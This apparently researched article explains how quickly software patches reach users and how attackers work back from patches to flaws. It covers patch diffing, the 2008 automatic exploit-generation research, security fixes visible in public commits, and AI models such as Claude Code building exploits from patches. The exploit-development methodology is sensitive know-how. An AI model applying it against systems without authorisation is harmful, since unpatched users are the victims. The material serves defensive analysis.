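Companies that can't keep up can use Extended Stable, a version of Chrome that Google introduced in 2021. It has a main release every eight weeks and security updates in between, though Mineer warned from the start that these wouldn't include every fix. Under the four-week cycle, Extended Stable and the regular channel shipped the same version for the first four weeks of each eight-week period, according to Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle*. A company on Extended Stable gets more time to test but may have known flaws that it can't patch without changing channels. Mason and Ravichandran now recommend the two-week version for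 most company users and call it "the most secure choice".

Other browsers have also sped up their releases. Firefox moved to a four-week cycle in 2020, according to ITPro's *Google speeds up Chrome update cycle to four weeks*. Its maker, Mozilla, has since gone from roughly monthly to roughly weekly point releases, which are small updates between the main versions. Google says Microsoft and Brave are adopting faster releases too.

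### A faulty file on 8.5 million machines

The worst recent example of a bad update came from CrowdStrike, a security company that sells Falcon, a program that watches company computers for attacks. Attack methods change quickly, so CrowdStrike sends Falcon small files of detection rules without changing the program. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent one of these files to Windows machines, and those that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes.

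By then the file had affected an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran essential services. TechTarget reports that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the new type of rule, which could check 21 pieces of information about an event on the machine, and Falcon, which supplied only 20. In earlier rules of this type, the 21st entry was a wildcard that matched any value, so Falcon never tried to read the missing item. One of the two rules sent on 19 July required a particular value there, which made Falcon read past the end of its list. Because this part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the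 core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule in March and sent out four such rules without trouble, but the tests and those four rules all used the wildcard, so they could not expose the fault. The company's automatic checker approved the new file because it also assumed that Falcon would supply 21 items.

Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that hadn't yet received it. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many affected machines crashed again at every restart, and staff had to remove the file by hand. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days after the file was withdrawn.

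CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rule files were exempt from all of this because they were meant to arrive quickly. After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending new rules to a small test group first, then to larger and larger groups, pausing to look for crashes before each step. It also let customers choose when and where to install the rules, and changed Falcon so that a missing item would no longer cause a crash.

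A staged rollout would have limited the damage from the faulty file. If CrowdStrike had sent it to only 1% of the machines that later crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. Even without staging, Chrome's updater spreads a fault more slowly. With checks every five hours, about 26% of running machines would contact the server in 78 minutes. If the server offered the update at only 5% of those checks, about 1.3% of running machines would get it. A faulty browser is also easier to repair, because Windows and the updater normally keep working.

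Each extra rollout stage makes the last group wait longer for protection. A day of testing could be too long for a detection rule aimed at an attack already under way, but an hour on a small group would have been enough to expose a fault that crashed machines almost immediately.

### Signed updates

An updater can install new code on every machine that uses it, which makes it a valuable target. An attacker who could send fake updates wouldn't need to find a flaw in the browser. Chrome's updater guards against this with digital signatures. Google signs each package with a private key, and the updater contains the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. If an attacker changes the package on its way to the machine, the signature no longer matches.

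The server's reply also needs protection, because an attacker could otherwise falsely tell a machine that no update exists and keep it on a vulnerable version. Chromium signs these replies with a separate protocol designed to work even if an attacker has broken the connection's normal encryption. The attacker could still block the connection, but couldn't forge a reply.

A signature shows who approved an update but not whether the update is safe. In 2019 attackers got into the systems that SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, used to build its product. The following year SolarWinds unknowingly signed and distributed the attackers' code in its normal updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Staged rollouts do little to stop this kind of attack, because malicious code can run without causing the crashes that vendors look for.

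### The EU's rule on automatic updates

The European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in 2024, and its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. If automatic security updates suit a product, its maker must turn them on by default and have them install "within an appropriate timeframe". Users must be able to postpone an update or opt out of automatic updates through a clear and simple setting. In early 2009, Chrome gave users no way to turn updates off, so it would not have met the opt-out requirement.

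The Act doesn't define an appropriate timeframe. Its introductory text exempts parts meant for use inside other products, and products whose users wouldn't reasonably expect automatic updates. The main examples are products used in professional networks and industrial sites, where an unplanned update could interrupt operations. Makers of exempt products must still tell users about vulnerabilities and provide security updates without delay. A company that breaks the Act's main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

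Browser makers may find another rule harder to follow. It requires them, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from new features, so that users can get a fix without accepting a redesign. Chrome's main releases combine the two. Extended Stable gives companies longer between new features but leaves out some of the security fixes. Google could argue that complete separation isn't feasible because keeping several old versions fully patched takes a lot of engineering work. Regulators would then have to decide whether that is a good enough reason.

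Products on the market before 11 December 2027 don't have to meet these requirements unless the maker substantially modifies them after that date. An old device without automatic updates can therefore legally stay that way, and attackers can keep exploiting any flaw its owner hasn't patched. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands* reports that the European Commission has published guidance on what counts as a substantial modification. The Commission also cited the cybersecurity abilities of the newest AI models as a reason to implement the Act quickly.

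## How attackers work back from a patch to the flaw

An attacker looking for a new flaw in a large program may have to search millions of lines of code. A patch narrows the search to the code the vendor just changed. Attackers and defenders have both used this shortcut for more than twenty years, and in 2008 researchers showed that a computer could do part of the work in minutes.

### Comparing the two versions

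Patch diffing starts with copies of the program from before and after the patch. The old version is on any machine that hasn't been updated, and the new one comes from the vendor's servers. If the source code is secret, both copies are machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs.

Suppose a program prints name badges that have room for 20 letters. In plain English, the patch adds one line.

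| Old version | New version |
|---|---|
| Read the name from the file | Read the name from the file |
| | If the name has more than 20 letters, stop with an error |
| Copy the name onto the badge | Copy the name onto the badge |
| Print the badge | Print the badge |

Comparing the machine code byte by byte would show differences throughout the file, because one extra line shifts the code after it, as happens in Chrome's updates.

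Diffing tools compare structure instead. They split each version into functions, the parts of a program that each do one job, and build a control-flow graph for each one. Each box in the graph is a stretch of instructions that always run in order, and each arrow is a possible jump between boxes. Two functions with the same pattern of boxes and arrows are probably the same function, even if their addresses have changed.

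Most functions are identical in the old and new versions, so the attacker can ignore them. The attacker then ranks the rest, because an update may also contain new features and tidied-up code. Functions that have changed only slightly are a good place to start, since vendors tend to fix a flaw with as small a change as they can.

In the badge program, one function now compares a length with 20, then either copies the name or produces an error message. The attacker can conclude that the old version mishandled names of more than 20 letters. A name of 21 letters might do no harm, because compilers often leave a few spare bytes after a piece of data. A much longer name would probably crash the program, which would make it a proof of concept.

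Defenders use the same method. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) describes how the team behind an intrusion-prevention product used it on the flaw that the Blaster worm exploited. The people who discovered the flaw refused to publish any details, so the team compared the patched and unpatched files, built its own proof of concept and used that to write a rule to block attacks. By 2008 Errata Security was working back from patches a couple of times a month, and it expected somebody to have a working exploit for any major new flaw within 24 hours of the patch.

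### Turning the new check into a formula

In those days people did most of this by hand. When a press report in February 2004 described a tool that turned patches into attacks automatically, the reverse engineer Halvar Flake didn't believe it. In *Press seems to be Chinese Whispers* (2004), he called the idea "so crazy that no SF author would've come up with this". Four years later Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated a large part of the work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*.

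Call the vulnerable program P and the patched one P′. The task is to find an input x that P accepts and the new check in P′ rejects. To confirm that the input does damage, the researchers use a safety policy φ, a rule that classes each run of a program as safe or unsafe. An input x is an exploit if

φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe.

This definition is broad because it includes inputs that merely crash P. The method also works only for flaws that the vendor fixes by adding a check. If the badge program's vendor had made room for 100 letters instead, there would be no new check for an attacker to target.

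The paper's example is a program that reads a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and sets aside that many bytes of memory. It stores numbers in 32 bits, so they go back to zero after 4,294,967,295. If the input is 4,294,967,294, the sum is zero and the program sets aside no memory for data it is about to use. The patch checks that the sum is greater than the input.

To find a bad input, the system starts from the condition that the check fails. It works backwards through the instructions and rewrites the condition at each one, until only the input is left in it. Computer scientists call the result the weakest precondition. For even inputs it is

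(input is even) and not ((input + 2) mod 2³² > input),

where "mod 2³²" means that the sum goes back to zero at 2³². A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then finds the answer. Only 4,294,967,294 satisfies this formula, and the matching formula for odd inputs gives the numbers on either side of it. Finally, the system runs the old program on the answer to see whether it misbehaves. This weeds out new checks that have nothing to do with security.

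A real program has many routes from the input to the check, and the formula must include at least one that an attack can take. The researchers tried three ways of choosing the routes:

- **Dynamic analysis** records the program running on an ordinary input that reaches the check, and turns that single route into a formula. The formula is small and quick to solve. But somebody has to supply such an input, and the check may be impossible to fail on that route.
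- **Static analysis** covers every route from the reading of the input to the check, without running the program. It is more likely to include a usable route, but the formula can be too large for the solver.
- **Combined analysis** follows a recorded run part of the way and covers every route from there to the check.

Where the formula switches from following the recorded run to covering every route matters a great deal. One test flaw was in how Windows handled IGMP, a protocol for managing groups of machines that receive the same data. Covering the last two functions before the check meant 496 routes, and the solver could handle them. Adding one more function raised the number to 10,416, and the solver ran out of memory.

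### Results for five Microsoft programs

Brumley and colleagues tested the system on five Microsoft programs that already had patches. The times below are the fastest for each flaw and include the time taken to compare the unpatched and patched versions.

| Location of the flaw | Effect of the generated input | Analyses that worked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in Microsoft's web server | Revealed protected files | Dynamic | 28 seconds |
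| Windows graphics (GDI) | Crashed the program | All three | 119 seconds |
| Reader for PNG images | Crashed the program | Combined | 131 seconds |
| IGMP in Windows | Froze the machine | Combined | 186 seconds |
| Memory routine used by Internet Explorer | Crashed the browser | All three | 378 seconds |

Comparing the versions took longer than all the other steps combined in every case except the PNG reader. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had published an exploit for the web server, PNG or IGMP flaws.

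These times somewhat understate the work involved. They cover only the check that turned out to matter, on the assumption that an attacker could try all the checks at once on many hijacked machines. They also leave out the time people spent finding an ordinary web page, image or network message to record. But the attacker might not need many machines, because ranking by size of change put the right check first in four cases. The right check ranked third for Internet Explorer, where the comparison tool reported 21 changed functions and five new ones.

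The paper says the researchers also took control of the three programs that crashed. They chose what to overwrite, then repeated the attack until the program's memory happened to have the right layout. Three years later, Brumley (2011) made a smaller claim in his slides, *Symbolic Execution and Automated Exploit Generation*. He wrote that the earlier work automatically generated only inputs that violated new checks, "Not control flow hijacks". Both accounts can be true if the system found the crashing inputs and people did the rest, but the paper doesn't make clear which steps were automated.

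### The dispute over the word "exploit"

Errata Security called the paper overstated because its inputs weren't working exploits. It listed five steps between a patch and a working attack:

1. Find the changes that matter.
2. Work out which inputs make the old version of the changed function fail.
3. Build a complete file or network message that delivers those inputs to the function.
4. Turn the failure into control of the program.
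5. Adapt the attack to the different versions and set-ups of the target.

In its view, the system automated only the second step, which rarely takes a person more than a few minutes. Pusscat (2008), posting from the Metasploit project, which makes tools for testing attacks, agreed in *Re: Two thoughts for the day* that the system left out the slowest part, finding a way to reach the flaw. Another contributor to the Dailydave mailing list complained that the researchers wrote "exploit" when they meant a proof of concept that causes a crash.

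The critics were right about the three crashes, but the other two results were complete attacks. An attacker can steal passwords from a web server's protected files without taking control of the server, and a saboteur may only want to freeze a machine.

The criticism of the third step is only partly fair. The researchers recorded a web server handling a real request and Internet Explorer loading a real page, so those inputs could reach the flaw from outside the program. But somebody had to supply a request or page that already got close to the flaw. Many flaws are in libraries, which are code that several programs share. In the researchers' survey, 84% of Microsoft's security-related updates in 2006 changed libraries. For a library, a set of values passed directly to one function meets the paper's definition, even with no file or message to carry them.

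A reader commenting on Schneier's *Reverse-Engineering Exploits from Patches* (2008) doubted that every input that fails a patch's new check is an attack. For example, if a patch to a music program cuts the number of permitted copies to three, a request for four fails the check but isn't an attack. The system's final test should reject such cases, but at the time it could recognise only memory errors, so the researchers had to check the web server and IGMP results by hand.

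Brumley and colleagues argued that defenders should assume attackers are capable, and should therefore treat anyone with the patch as having an exploit, though they didn't claim that their method worked on every flaw. This is a sensible rule for planning, because underestimating attackers usually does more harm than overestimating them, but it doesn't establish how often attackers succeed. According to Microsoft figures in *Security patches advertise vulnerabilities* (Bicheno, 2008), 29.3% of known flaws in the company's products had public exploit code in 2006, and the share had fallen to 20.9% by August 2007. These are minimum figures, since attackers also keep exploits to themselves.

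Other specialists accepted the result but doubted that it would change much. Ollmann (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, thought criminals had little reason to pay for such a system, because the skilled people needed to build it, and to repair it whenever vendors changed their patches, could already write reliable exploits by hand fast enough. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, first covered the research under the headline *The Patch Window is Gone*. Within weeks, Clausing (2008), also writing for the center, called the result significant but the hype "over the top" in *More on automated exploit generation*.

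### A head start for the first recipients

The paper's main warning was about how patches spread. In the mid-2000s, Windows machines checked for updates at random intervals of 18 to 22 hours. *Planet Scale Software Updates* (Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues, 2006) studied three days of these checks from January 2006. About 80% of the internet addresses in the data had appeared by the end of the first day.

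Brumley and colleagues concluded that a patch took about 24 hours to become available to 80% of machines. If always-on machines check for patches at evenly spread times, only about 5% of them have checked after an hour. An attacker who gets the patch in the first minute and builds an exploit in the next five minutes has most of a day to attack the rest. They cite the Slammer worm as proof that an attack can take only minutes. A staged rollout gives the attacker even more time.

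The 80% figure probably overstates how fast distribution was. It is a share of the addresses seen in three days, so it leaves out machines that stayed off or never checked. It also counts checks, and a machine that checked for a patch may not have installed it. But among machines that used the service, Gkantsidis and colleagues found that the share still needing a newly released patch fell below 20% by the end of the second day of their measurements.

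The comparison with Slammer is weaker because none of the five test flaws could have supported a worm like it. The three that might give an attacker control worked only if somebody opened a web page or an image, the IGMP flaw only froze machines, and the web server flaw only revealed files. An attacker with an early exploit for the Internet Explorer flaw could have put it on hacked websites, as criminals in fact did, but would have had to wait for visitors.

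### Obfuscation, encryption and faster delivery

Brumley and colleagues suggested three ways to protect machines still waiting for a patch. The first is for the vendor to obfuscate the patch by rewriting large parts of the program without changing what they do, hiding the fix among thousands of differences. This would require no changes to the update servers and would probably defeat the comparison tool used in the 2008 tests. But a better tool could compare what the instructions do and detect, for example, that two different instructions both double a number.

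Errata Security predicted an arms race and warned that obfuscation would delay patches and make them more likely to be faulty. It still thought obfuscation worth considering for a few critical flaws. Obfuscated updates would also be larger, because a patch can be much smaller than the file it updates only when much of that file stays the same. In a major Windows XP update, the average file was 73.2 kilobytes and the average patch was 32.9.

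Encryption addresses the head start more directly. The vendor distributes an encrypted patch over a day or more, then publishes the key that unlocks it. Because the key is tiny, every online machine can get it at almost the same moment, and nobody can study the patch before then. However, Gkantsidis and colleagues estimated that only about 20% of machines were always online, so many others could be offline when the key came out. Holding back the key also delays a finished fix, which leaves machines vulnerable for longer if attackers are already using the flaw.

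Encrypting the update would do little to protect the office desktop in the photo viewer example. The office's staff couldn't have started testing the update until they had the key, and attackers would have begun comparing the two versions that same day.

The third suggestion was to deliver patches faster by having machines download them from each other as well as from the vendor. In simulations by Gkantsidis and colleagues, this cut the load on Microsoft's servers by more than 90% if each machine sent out as much data as it received. The vendor could then let machines check for patches more often. Digital signatures would protect the patch from tampering, but a machine that requests a patch from a stranger's computer reveals that it is still vulnerable. Brumley and colleagues weren't sure that even sharing patches this way would be fast enough against an exploit that takes minutes to generate.

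Encryption looks the most useful of the three for home machines that install updates automatically, provided attacks haven't started yet. None of them helps a ticket kiosk that nobody maintains, or a browser that has downloaded its fix but hasn't restarted.

### From a located flaw to a working attack

An attacker who has found a flaw and made the program crash still has much work to do, and many crashes cannot be turned into a working attack. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, an article about later research at Carnegie Mellon, describes a test of 1,168 programs from the Debian version of Linux. Unusual inputs exposed 52 separate bugs, but only five of them let an attacker take control.

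Modern systems also have protections that make it harder for an attacker to take control. Data execution prevention lets a program either write to an area of memory or run code from it, but not both, so an attacker who hides code in a file can't run it. Attackers usually get round this by stringing together pieces of code already in the program. Address space layout randomisation makes that harder by putting code and data in unpredictable places in memory. A wrong guess normally crashes the program, and a victim may notice repeated crashes, so attackers often need a second flaw that reveals where the code and data are.

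The attack then has to work reliably on other people's machines. Memory layouts differ between versions of Windows and between language editions, so an exploit that works on the attacker's computer may fail on most others. Errata Security wrote that ready-made code for taking control worked only about half the time, and that the other cases could take several days. Its staff usually adapted an exploit only to the versions they cared about.

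Researchers soon automated more of this. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, built a system that found flaws without using a patch and wrote exploits for them. It produced 16 exploits that took control of programs from 14 open-source projects, including two that used previously unknown flaws. But these programs were fairly small. As of February 2013, according to *Automatic Exploit Generation*, flaws deep inside software as large as Internet Explorer were still typically out of reach. Heelan, in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, says that research before 2016 concentrated on one simple kind of buffer overflow, and doubts that the designs from that research could have handled harder flaws and modern protections. People therefore kept doing the difficult steps by hand until language models began to do them.

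Finally, an attacker needs targets. A flaw in a web server is useful only if outsiders can reach servers that still run the old version, and a flaw in an image viewer only if people open the attacker's picture. Intrusion-prevention systems may also block the attack before it reaches the target, especially if it uses standard code that they already detect.

This work gave defenders extra time, but not much for the flaws that criminals wanted most. In 2008 Ollmann reported that criminals were paying more and more for exploits available within hours of a patch, though the same exploits were worth almost nothing a day or two later.

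## Fixes that become public before users get them

Attackers get a Windows patch at the same time as Microsoft's customers. With open-source software, attackers can often get a fix before users do. Projects such as Firefox, Chromium and Linux keep their source code in a public repository, which records every change, called a commit, with its author, date and a short description. When a commit fixes a vulnerability, anyone can read the fix that day in source code, which is easier to follow than machine code. Users have to wait for the next update. This wait, called the release delay, was 18 days for the photo viewer.

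Part of the delay is useful. Chrome's engineers test a fix in the main copy of the code, copy it into the versions people use (backporting), and then wait for the next scheduled update. Meanwhile, people who run preview versions of Chrome have the fix and can report crashes before everyone else gets it.

### Picking out the security fixes in Firefox

Developers long assumed that attackers wouldn't find a security fix among ordinary commits. Barth, Li and colleagues (2011) tested this in *How Open Should Open Source Be?* using the public records of Firefox 3. Its main repository received about 39 commits a day, but a security fix only about once every three days.

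The easiest way to find the fixes didn't require reading any code. Firefox commit descriptions usually included a bug number, and Mozilla kept reports of security bugs private. An attacker could look up each number, and if access to the report was denied, the commit was almost certainly a security fix. On 260 of 300 days, this method would have revealed at least one fix that users didn't have yet. People connected with the Metasploit project had already used it, and Mozilla had started to disguise its commit descriptions.

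The researchers then assumed that Mozilla had disguised the descriptions perfectly, and built a classifier that used only the remaining information: the author, the part of the program, the type of file, the size of the change and the time. They used standard software with its default settings. For each day of the test, they trained the classifier on fixes that Mozilla had already announced, then used it to rank newer commits by how likely they were to be security fixes.

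It was bad at classifying commits as fixes or not, and gave many fixes about the same score as ordinary commits. But an attacker needs only one fix, and on 34% of days the top-ranked commit was a fix. The table shows how many extra days of exposure an attacker would have gained by reading one or two commits a day. A day counts if the attacker has already found a fix that Mozilla hasn't yet shipped.

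| Commits read each day | Firefox 3 (229 days), with classifier | Firefox 3, random order | Firefox 3.5 (about 5.5 months), with classifier | Firefox 3.5, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 days | 47 days | 97 days | 25 days |
| 2 | 148 days | 82 days | 113 days | 44 days |

Reading commits in random order is surprisingly effective, because a fix stays useful to the attacker until the next update. If n commits are waiting and s of them are security fixes, an attacker reading in random order reaches the first fix after (n + 1)/(s + 1) commits on average. With 36 commits and one fix, the average is 18.5, the lowest in the study. After a month, with 1,209 commits and ten fixes, the average is 110. The classifier helps most when the attacker has little time. For an attacker who read seven or more commits a day, random order worked just as well.

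Hiding more of the record would not have helped much. The author's name was the most useful clue, since only 38 of 516 contributors had written a security fix, but removing it would have delayed the attacker by only about eight days on average. Mozilla's agreement with its contributors also prevented it from hiding their names.

These figures assume that the attacker recognises a fix on sight and can use it immediately, but attackers miss things and need time to write an exploit. According to the study, an attacker who overlooked one fix a day would still have gained 83 days by reading three commits a day. The results leave out the first 50 days, when the classifier had too few examples to learn from. Firefox now releases updates more often, so each fix should give an attacker fewer days, though Xiao and colleagues still found a median wait of 19 days.

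### Weeks in public view

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, looked for the same delay in 682 open-source projects. They matched 3,094 CVEs to the commits that fixed them and compared the date of each fix with the earliest public announcement they could find. Developers had committed nearly 70% of the fixes before the announcement, more than half of them over a week before and more than a third over a month before. (A magazine version, Li and Paxson (2018), says that more than half were over two weeks early.)

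They measured the time until disclosure rather than the time until release. The two are often close, because projects usually announce a flaw with the new release or soon after it. But many open-source projects don't deliver updates to users themselves, so users may wait longer while a Linux distribution picks up the new release and passes it on.

Developers fixed 88.1% of severe flaws before disclosure, compared with 58.8% of minor ones. But among the flaws fixed before disclosure, fixes for severe ones were public for about as long as the others. Projects seem to put all their fixes into the next regular release, so an attacker watching the repository gets about the same head start on severe flaws as on others.

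### How much Chrome has shortened the wait

Since 2019, Google has published figures for how long Chrome fixes are public before users get them. Its *Q3 2019 Summary from Chrome Security* gives a median of about 33 days for Chrome 76 and 19 for Chrome 77. Engineers had begun to copy more fixes straight into the current version and had added a security update halfway through each six-week cycle. Security updates every two weeks then brought the median down to 15 days for Chrome 78, according to the next quarter's summary, quoted in TechRadar's *Google will get faster at releasing Chrome security patches*.

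When Google switched Chrome to weekly updates, it expected fixes to arrive 3.5 days sooner on average (*An update on Chrome security updates*, 2023). A finished fix waits on average for half the time between updates, or 7 days with updates every two weeks and 3.5 days with weekly ones. If the total delay before the change was about 15 days, testing and copying the fix took roughly 8 of them, and more frequent updates don't shorten that part.

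Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says the company is trying out two security updates a week, which would save a further 1.75 days on average, less than the previous step saved. The post says that triage, fixing, testing and release now take one or two days, but also that fixes in the main code typically take weeks to reach most users. Both can be true if engineers copy severe fixes into the current version and leave the rest for the next main release. The post doesn't give a new median, so it's hard to tell how long a typical fix waits.

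### Products that wait for someone else's fix

Attackers can read a fix to Chromium's code the whole time that other products using the code are still adopting it. Microsoft Edge, Brave and Samsung's browser all use Chromium, and their makers have to combine each fix with their own changes, then test and release the result. Google can shorten only its own part of this process. Many desktop apps, including Slack and Discord, also contain a copy of Chromium through a toolkit called Electron. Electron's maintainers have to adopt the fix first, and then each app's developers have to release a new version.

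Version numbers are only a rough guide to which browsers are missing security fixes. Some browsers deliberately stay on an older version and copy the fixes into it, according to Chromium Drift, a website that tracks how far other browsers trail Chrome.

Chrome also waits for fixes from other projects. Chromium and its related projects depend on more than 2,300 outside components, and Google ships about 1,700 of them to users in some form. In 2026 it started to move them all to automatic updates, so that it picks up new versions without waiting for a vulnerability report.

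Some fixes go through more steps before they reach Android phones. The Chrome app gets its updates through the app store, but a fix for the Linux kernel or a graphics driver has to go into the phone's system software. The supplier gives the fix to the phone maker, which adds it to its own version of Android and tests it, and some mobile networks then run their own tests. A phone maker with dozens of models may have to repeat its work for each one, and may have stopped supporting the oldest. The resulting delay is the "upstream patch gap" that Willis described at Project Zero.

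### Drupal: an attack in 51 minutes

The Drupal project, which makes free software for running websites, avoids most of the release delay by keeping serious fixes private until the update is ready. In May 2026, it announced a critical update more than 48 hours in advance and asked site operators to keep time free on Wednesday 20 May. The update fixed a flaw that let outsiders insert their own commands into a site's database queries (SQL injection) without logging in.

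Researchers at the security company Miggo were also waiting, and had Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, watch the parts of the repository where the fix would appear. Miggo's co-founder Itai Goldman wrote in SC Media that the researchers had a working exploit 51 minutes after Drupal published the patch. Claude got stuck once and a human researcher had to help. Miggo's *The Death of Patch-First* (2026) puts the cost of the AI model at less than $10.

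Goldman estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days. That is only a guess, and his company benefits if customers think patching alone is too slow. The exploit worked, but the test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Drupal's notice had let the team prepare its research before the timing started, and the team controlled the copy of Drupal it attacked.

Other people posted the changed code on social media within hours, and somebody published a test for detecting the flaw the same day, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-9082*. OffSeq's *Drupal Vulnerability in Hacker Crosshairs Shortly After Disclosure* (2026) reports that the security firm Imperva later counted over 15,000 attempted attacks on nearly 6,000 sites. These were attempts, not break-ins, and the flaw affected only sites that used the PostgreSQL database.

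The advance notice probably helped operators more than attackers. It let operators have staff ready to install the patch within minutes, without revealing where the flaw was. But its vagueness wasted some people's time. Before the release, California's Cal OES told agencies in its *CSIC Cyber Advisory Upcoming Highly Critical Drupal Release* that the flaw didn't depend on how a site was set up, so operators with other databases had reason to prepare for an emergency that didn't affect them.

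Many organisations can't safely change a live website in 51 minutes. Goldman suggests they first block the attack some other way, for example by restricting access to the vulnerable feature, and install the patch once they have tested it.

### Dirty Frag: an embargo that lasted hours

Linux can't copy Drupal's method easily, because no single vendor ships it. Ubuntu, Red Hat and other distributions each build their own version of the kernel. People who find a serious flaw therefore often tell the distributions privately and agree on an embargo, which means that nobody will publish before a set date.

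In late April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a nine-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The security firm Theori had found it with the help of its own AI tools. According to The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*, Theori said at the time that it had found more flaws in the same part of the kernel, but it kept those private.

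An independent researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, had found a similar flaw, which he named Dirty Frag, and reported it to the kernel's security team on 30 April. Code Mastery Centre's *Dirty Frag Exposed* (2026) reports that he told the distributions on 7 May under an embargo until 12 May, but somebody else broke the embargo within hours by publishing an exploit. The people who run the distributions' private mailing list then asked Kim to publish what he had, and he released his description and exploit that day.

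*Dirty Frag* (Laovakul and Pawanawiwat, 2026) points out that no distribution had a patched kernel ready. Publishing a second exploit at that moment was less reckless than it looks, because the vulnerability was already public and, as LWN notes, Kim's release included a script for removing the vulnerable parts of the kernel. Administrators who could do without those parts had a defence while they waited for a patch.

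Reports differ on how the other person found the flaw. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* says that a developer who had spotted a related flaw, "Copy Fail 2", broke the embargo by accident. But Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* says that public kernel commits set off the early disclosure. If the developer worked from a commit, the embargo covered information that was already public, but if he found the flaw unaided, hiding the commit would have made no difference. In either case, Copy Fail had given people a good reason to search that part of the kernel, so expecting even five days of secrecy was optimistic.

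### Ways of hiding a fix

People other than attackers also read commits. The makers of other Chromium browsers read them to decide which changes to copy, distributions do the same for Linux, and security firms use them to write rules that detect attacks. Hiding a fix from attackers also makes these people's work harder.

Restricting access to bug reports is the most common method. In *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the release notes for a Chrome update with 370 security fixes, Google says it may keep bug details private until most users have the update, and for longer if other projects still need to fix the same flaw in a shared library. This keeps the finder's explanation, and perhaps a proof of concept, away from attackers. But the Firefox trick shows that a locked report can lead attackers straight to the fix if the commit gives the report's number. The lock also makes it harder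 for another browser's engineers to judge how severe the flaw is and whether their own version has it.

Developers can also withhold the test that normally comes with a good fix. The test feeds the program the input that used to trigger the flaw and checks that the program now handles it safely. That input may give an attacker a ready-made proof of concept. Withholding the test until users have the update removes this shortcut and does the project little harm, as long as somebody remembers to add it later. In the meantime, though, people who copy the fix into an older version have no easy way to check that it works there, and a later change could undo the fix without anyone noticing.

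Vague commit messages are the weakest of these methods. Li and Paxson tried to train a program to recognise security fixes from their messages alone but couldn't make it accurate enough, so messages may reveal less than developers fear. The code still reveals a lot. In the same study, the median security fix changed 7 lines, compared with 16 for other bug fixes, and a small new length check is easy to recognise even with a vague description. Vague messages may mislead defenders more often than attackers, because a distribution choosing which of hundreds of commits to copy may skip one labelled "tidy up image code". Ressler (2023), in *The Chromium Chronicle #32*, tells Chrome's developers to ship fixes quickly instead of disguising code or messages, because attackers "will work around this".

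Barth and colleagues preferred a private branch. Developers would write the fix in a hidden copy of the code, let trusted testers try it, and publish it on the day the update ships. This would cut the release delay to almost nothing. For the photo viewer, the home laptop's patch gap would fall from 19 days to one, and the office desktop's from 53 to 35.

The main drawback is less testing, because the thousands of people who run preview versions of Firefox would no longer try the fix before its release. Li and Paxson estimate that about 5% of security fixes cause new errors, and more of those errors would reach all users. A bigger group of testers would catch more errors but would also be easier for an attacker to join. Other browsers built on the same code would not see the fix early, so their users would become easier targets on the day the main browser released it.

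A project can reduce that last problem by giving partners the fix early. The Internet Systems Consortium, which maintains BIND, privately tells its customers and operating system makers about a flaw before it publishes the fix. Google has long given Android phone makers early access to fixes. But everyone outside the group, including small distributions and companies that build the software themselves, gets the fix later, and each new member makes a leak more likely.

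Partners could even send their users the compiled program before anyone publishes the source code. Users would get the fix sooner, but attackers could also start work sooner, because patch diffing works on machine code. People who read commits would be worse off than the attackers, because they would know that a fix existed but have no source code to copy it from. Many open-source licences also require distributors to provide the source, which limits how long a partner could withhold it.

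## AI models that turn patches into exploits

In 2008, Brumley and colleagues built a system that could find an input that failed a patch's new check, but people still did most of the work of turning a crash into control of a machine. Some language models can now do that work too. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how well models do it in a study published on 8 June 2026, and within three months an attacker was using a model on a real patch.

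### Eighteen Firefox patches

The first half of the study used 18 security patches to SpiderMonkey, the engine that runs JavaScript in Firefox. Mozilla shipped 15 of them in Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026 and three in Firefox 149 a month later. All 18 had been public for at least 90 days.

Each model worked in a Linux environment with a command line and a text editor but no internet access. It received:

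- the code change, without the test that Mozilla's engineers had written to go with it
- the name of the affected component and Mozilla's severity rating
- two copies of the engine, from the releases before and after the fix, both built to report memory errors as soon as they happen

The model didn't get Mozilla's advisory, the private bug report or the finder's proof of concept. It also didn't get the engineers' test, which could have given it a shortcut.

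Six Anthropic models made three attempts at each patch. An attempt ended when the model said it was finished or had used three million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. An automatic grader tested each proof of concept on both copies of the engine. This in effect checked the 2008 condition that an input must be unsafe in the original program, P, and safe in the patched program, P′.

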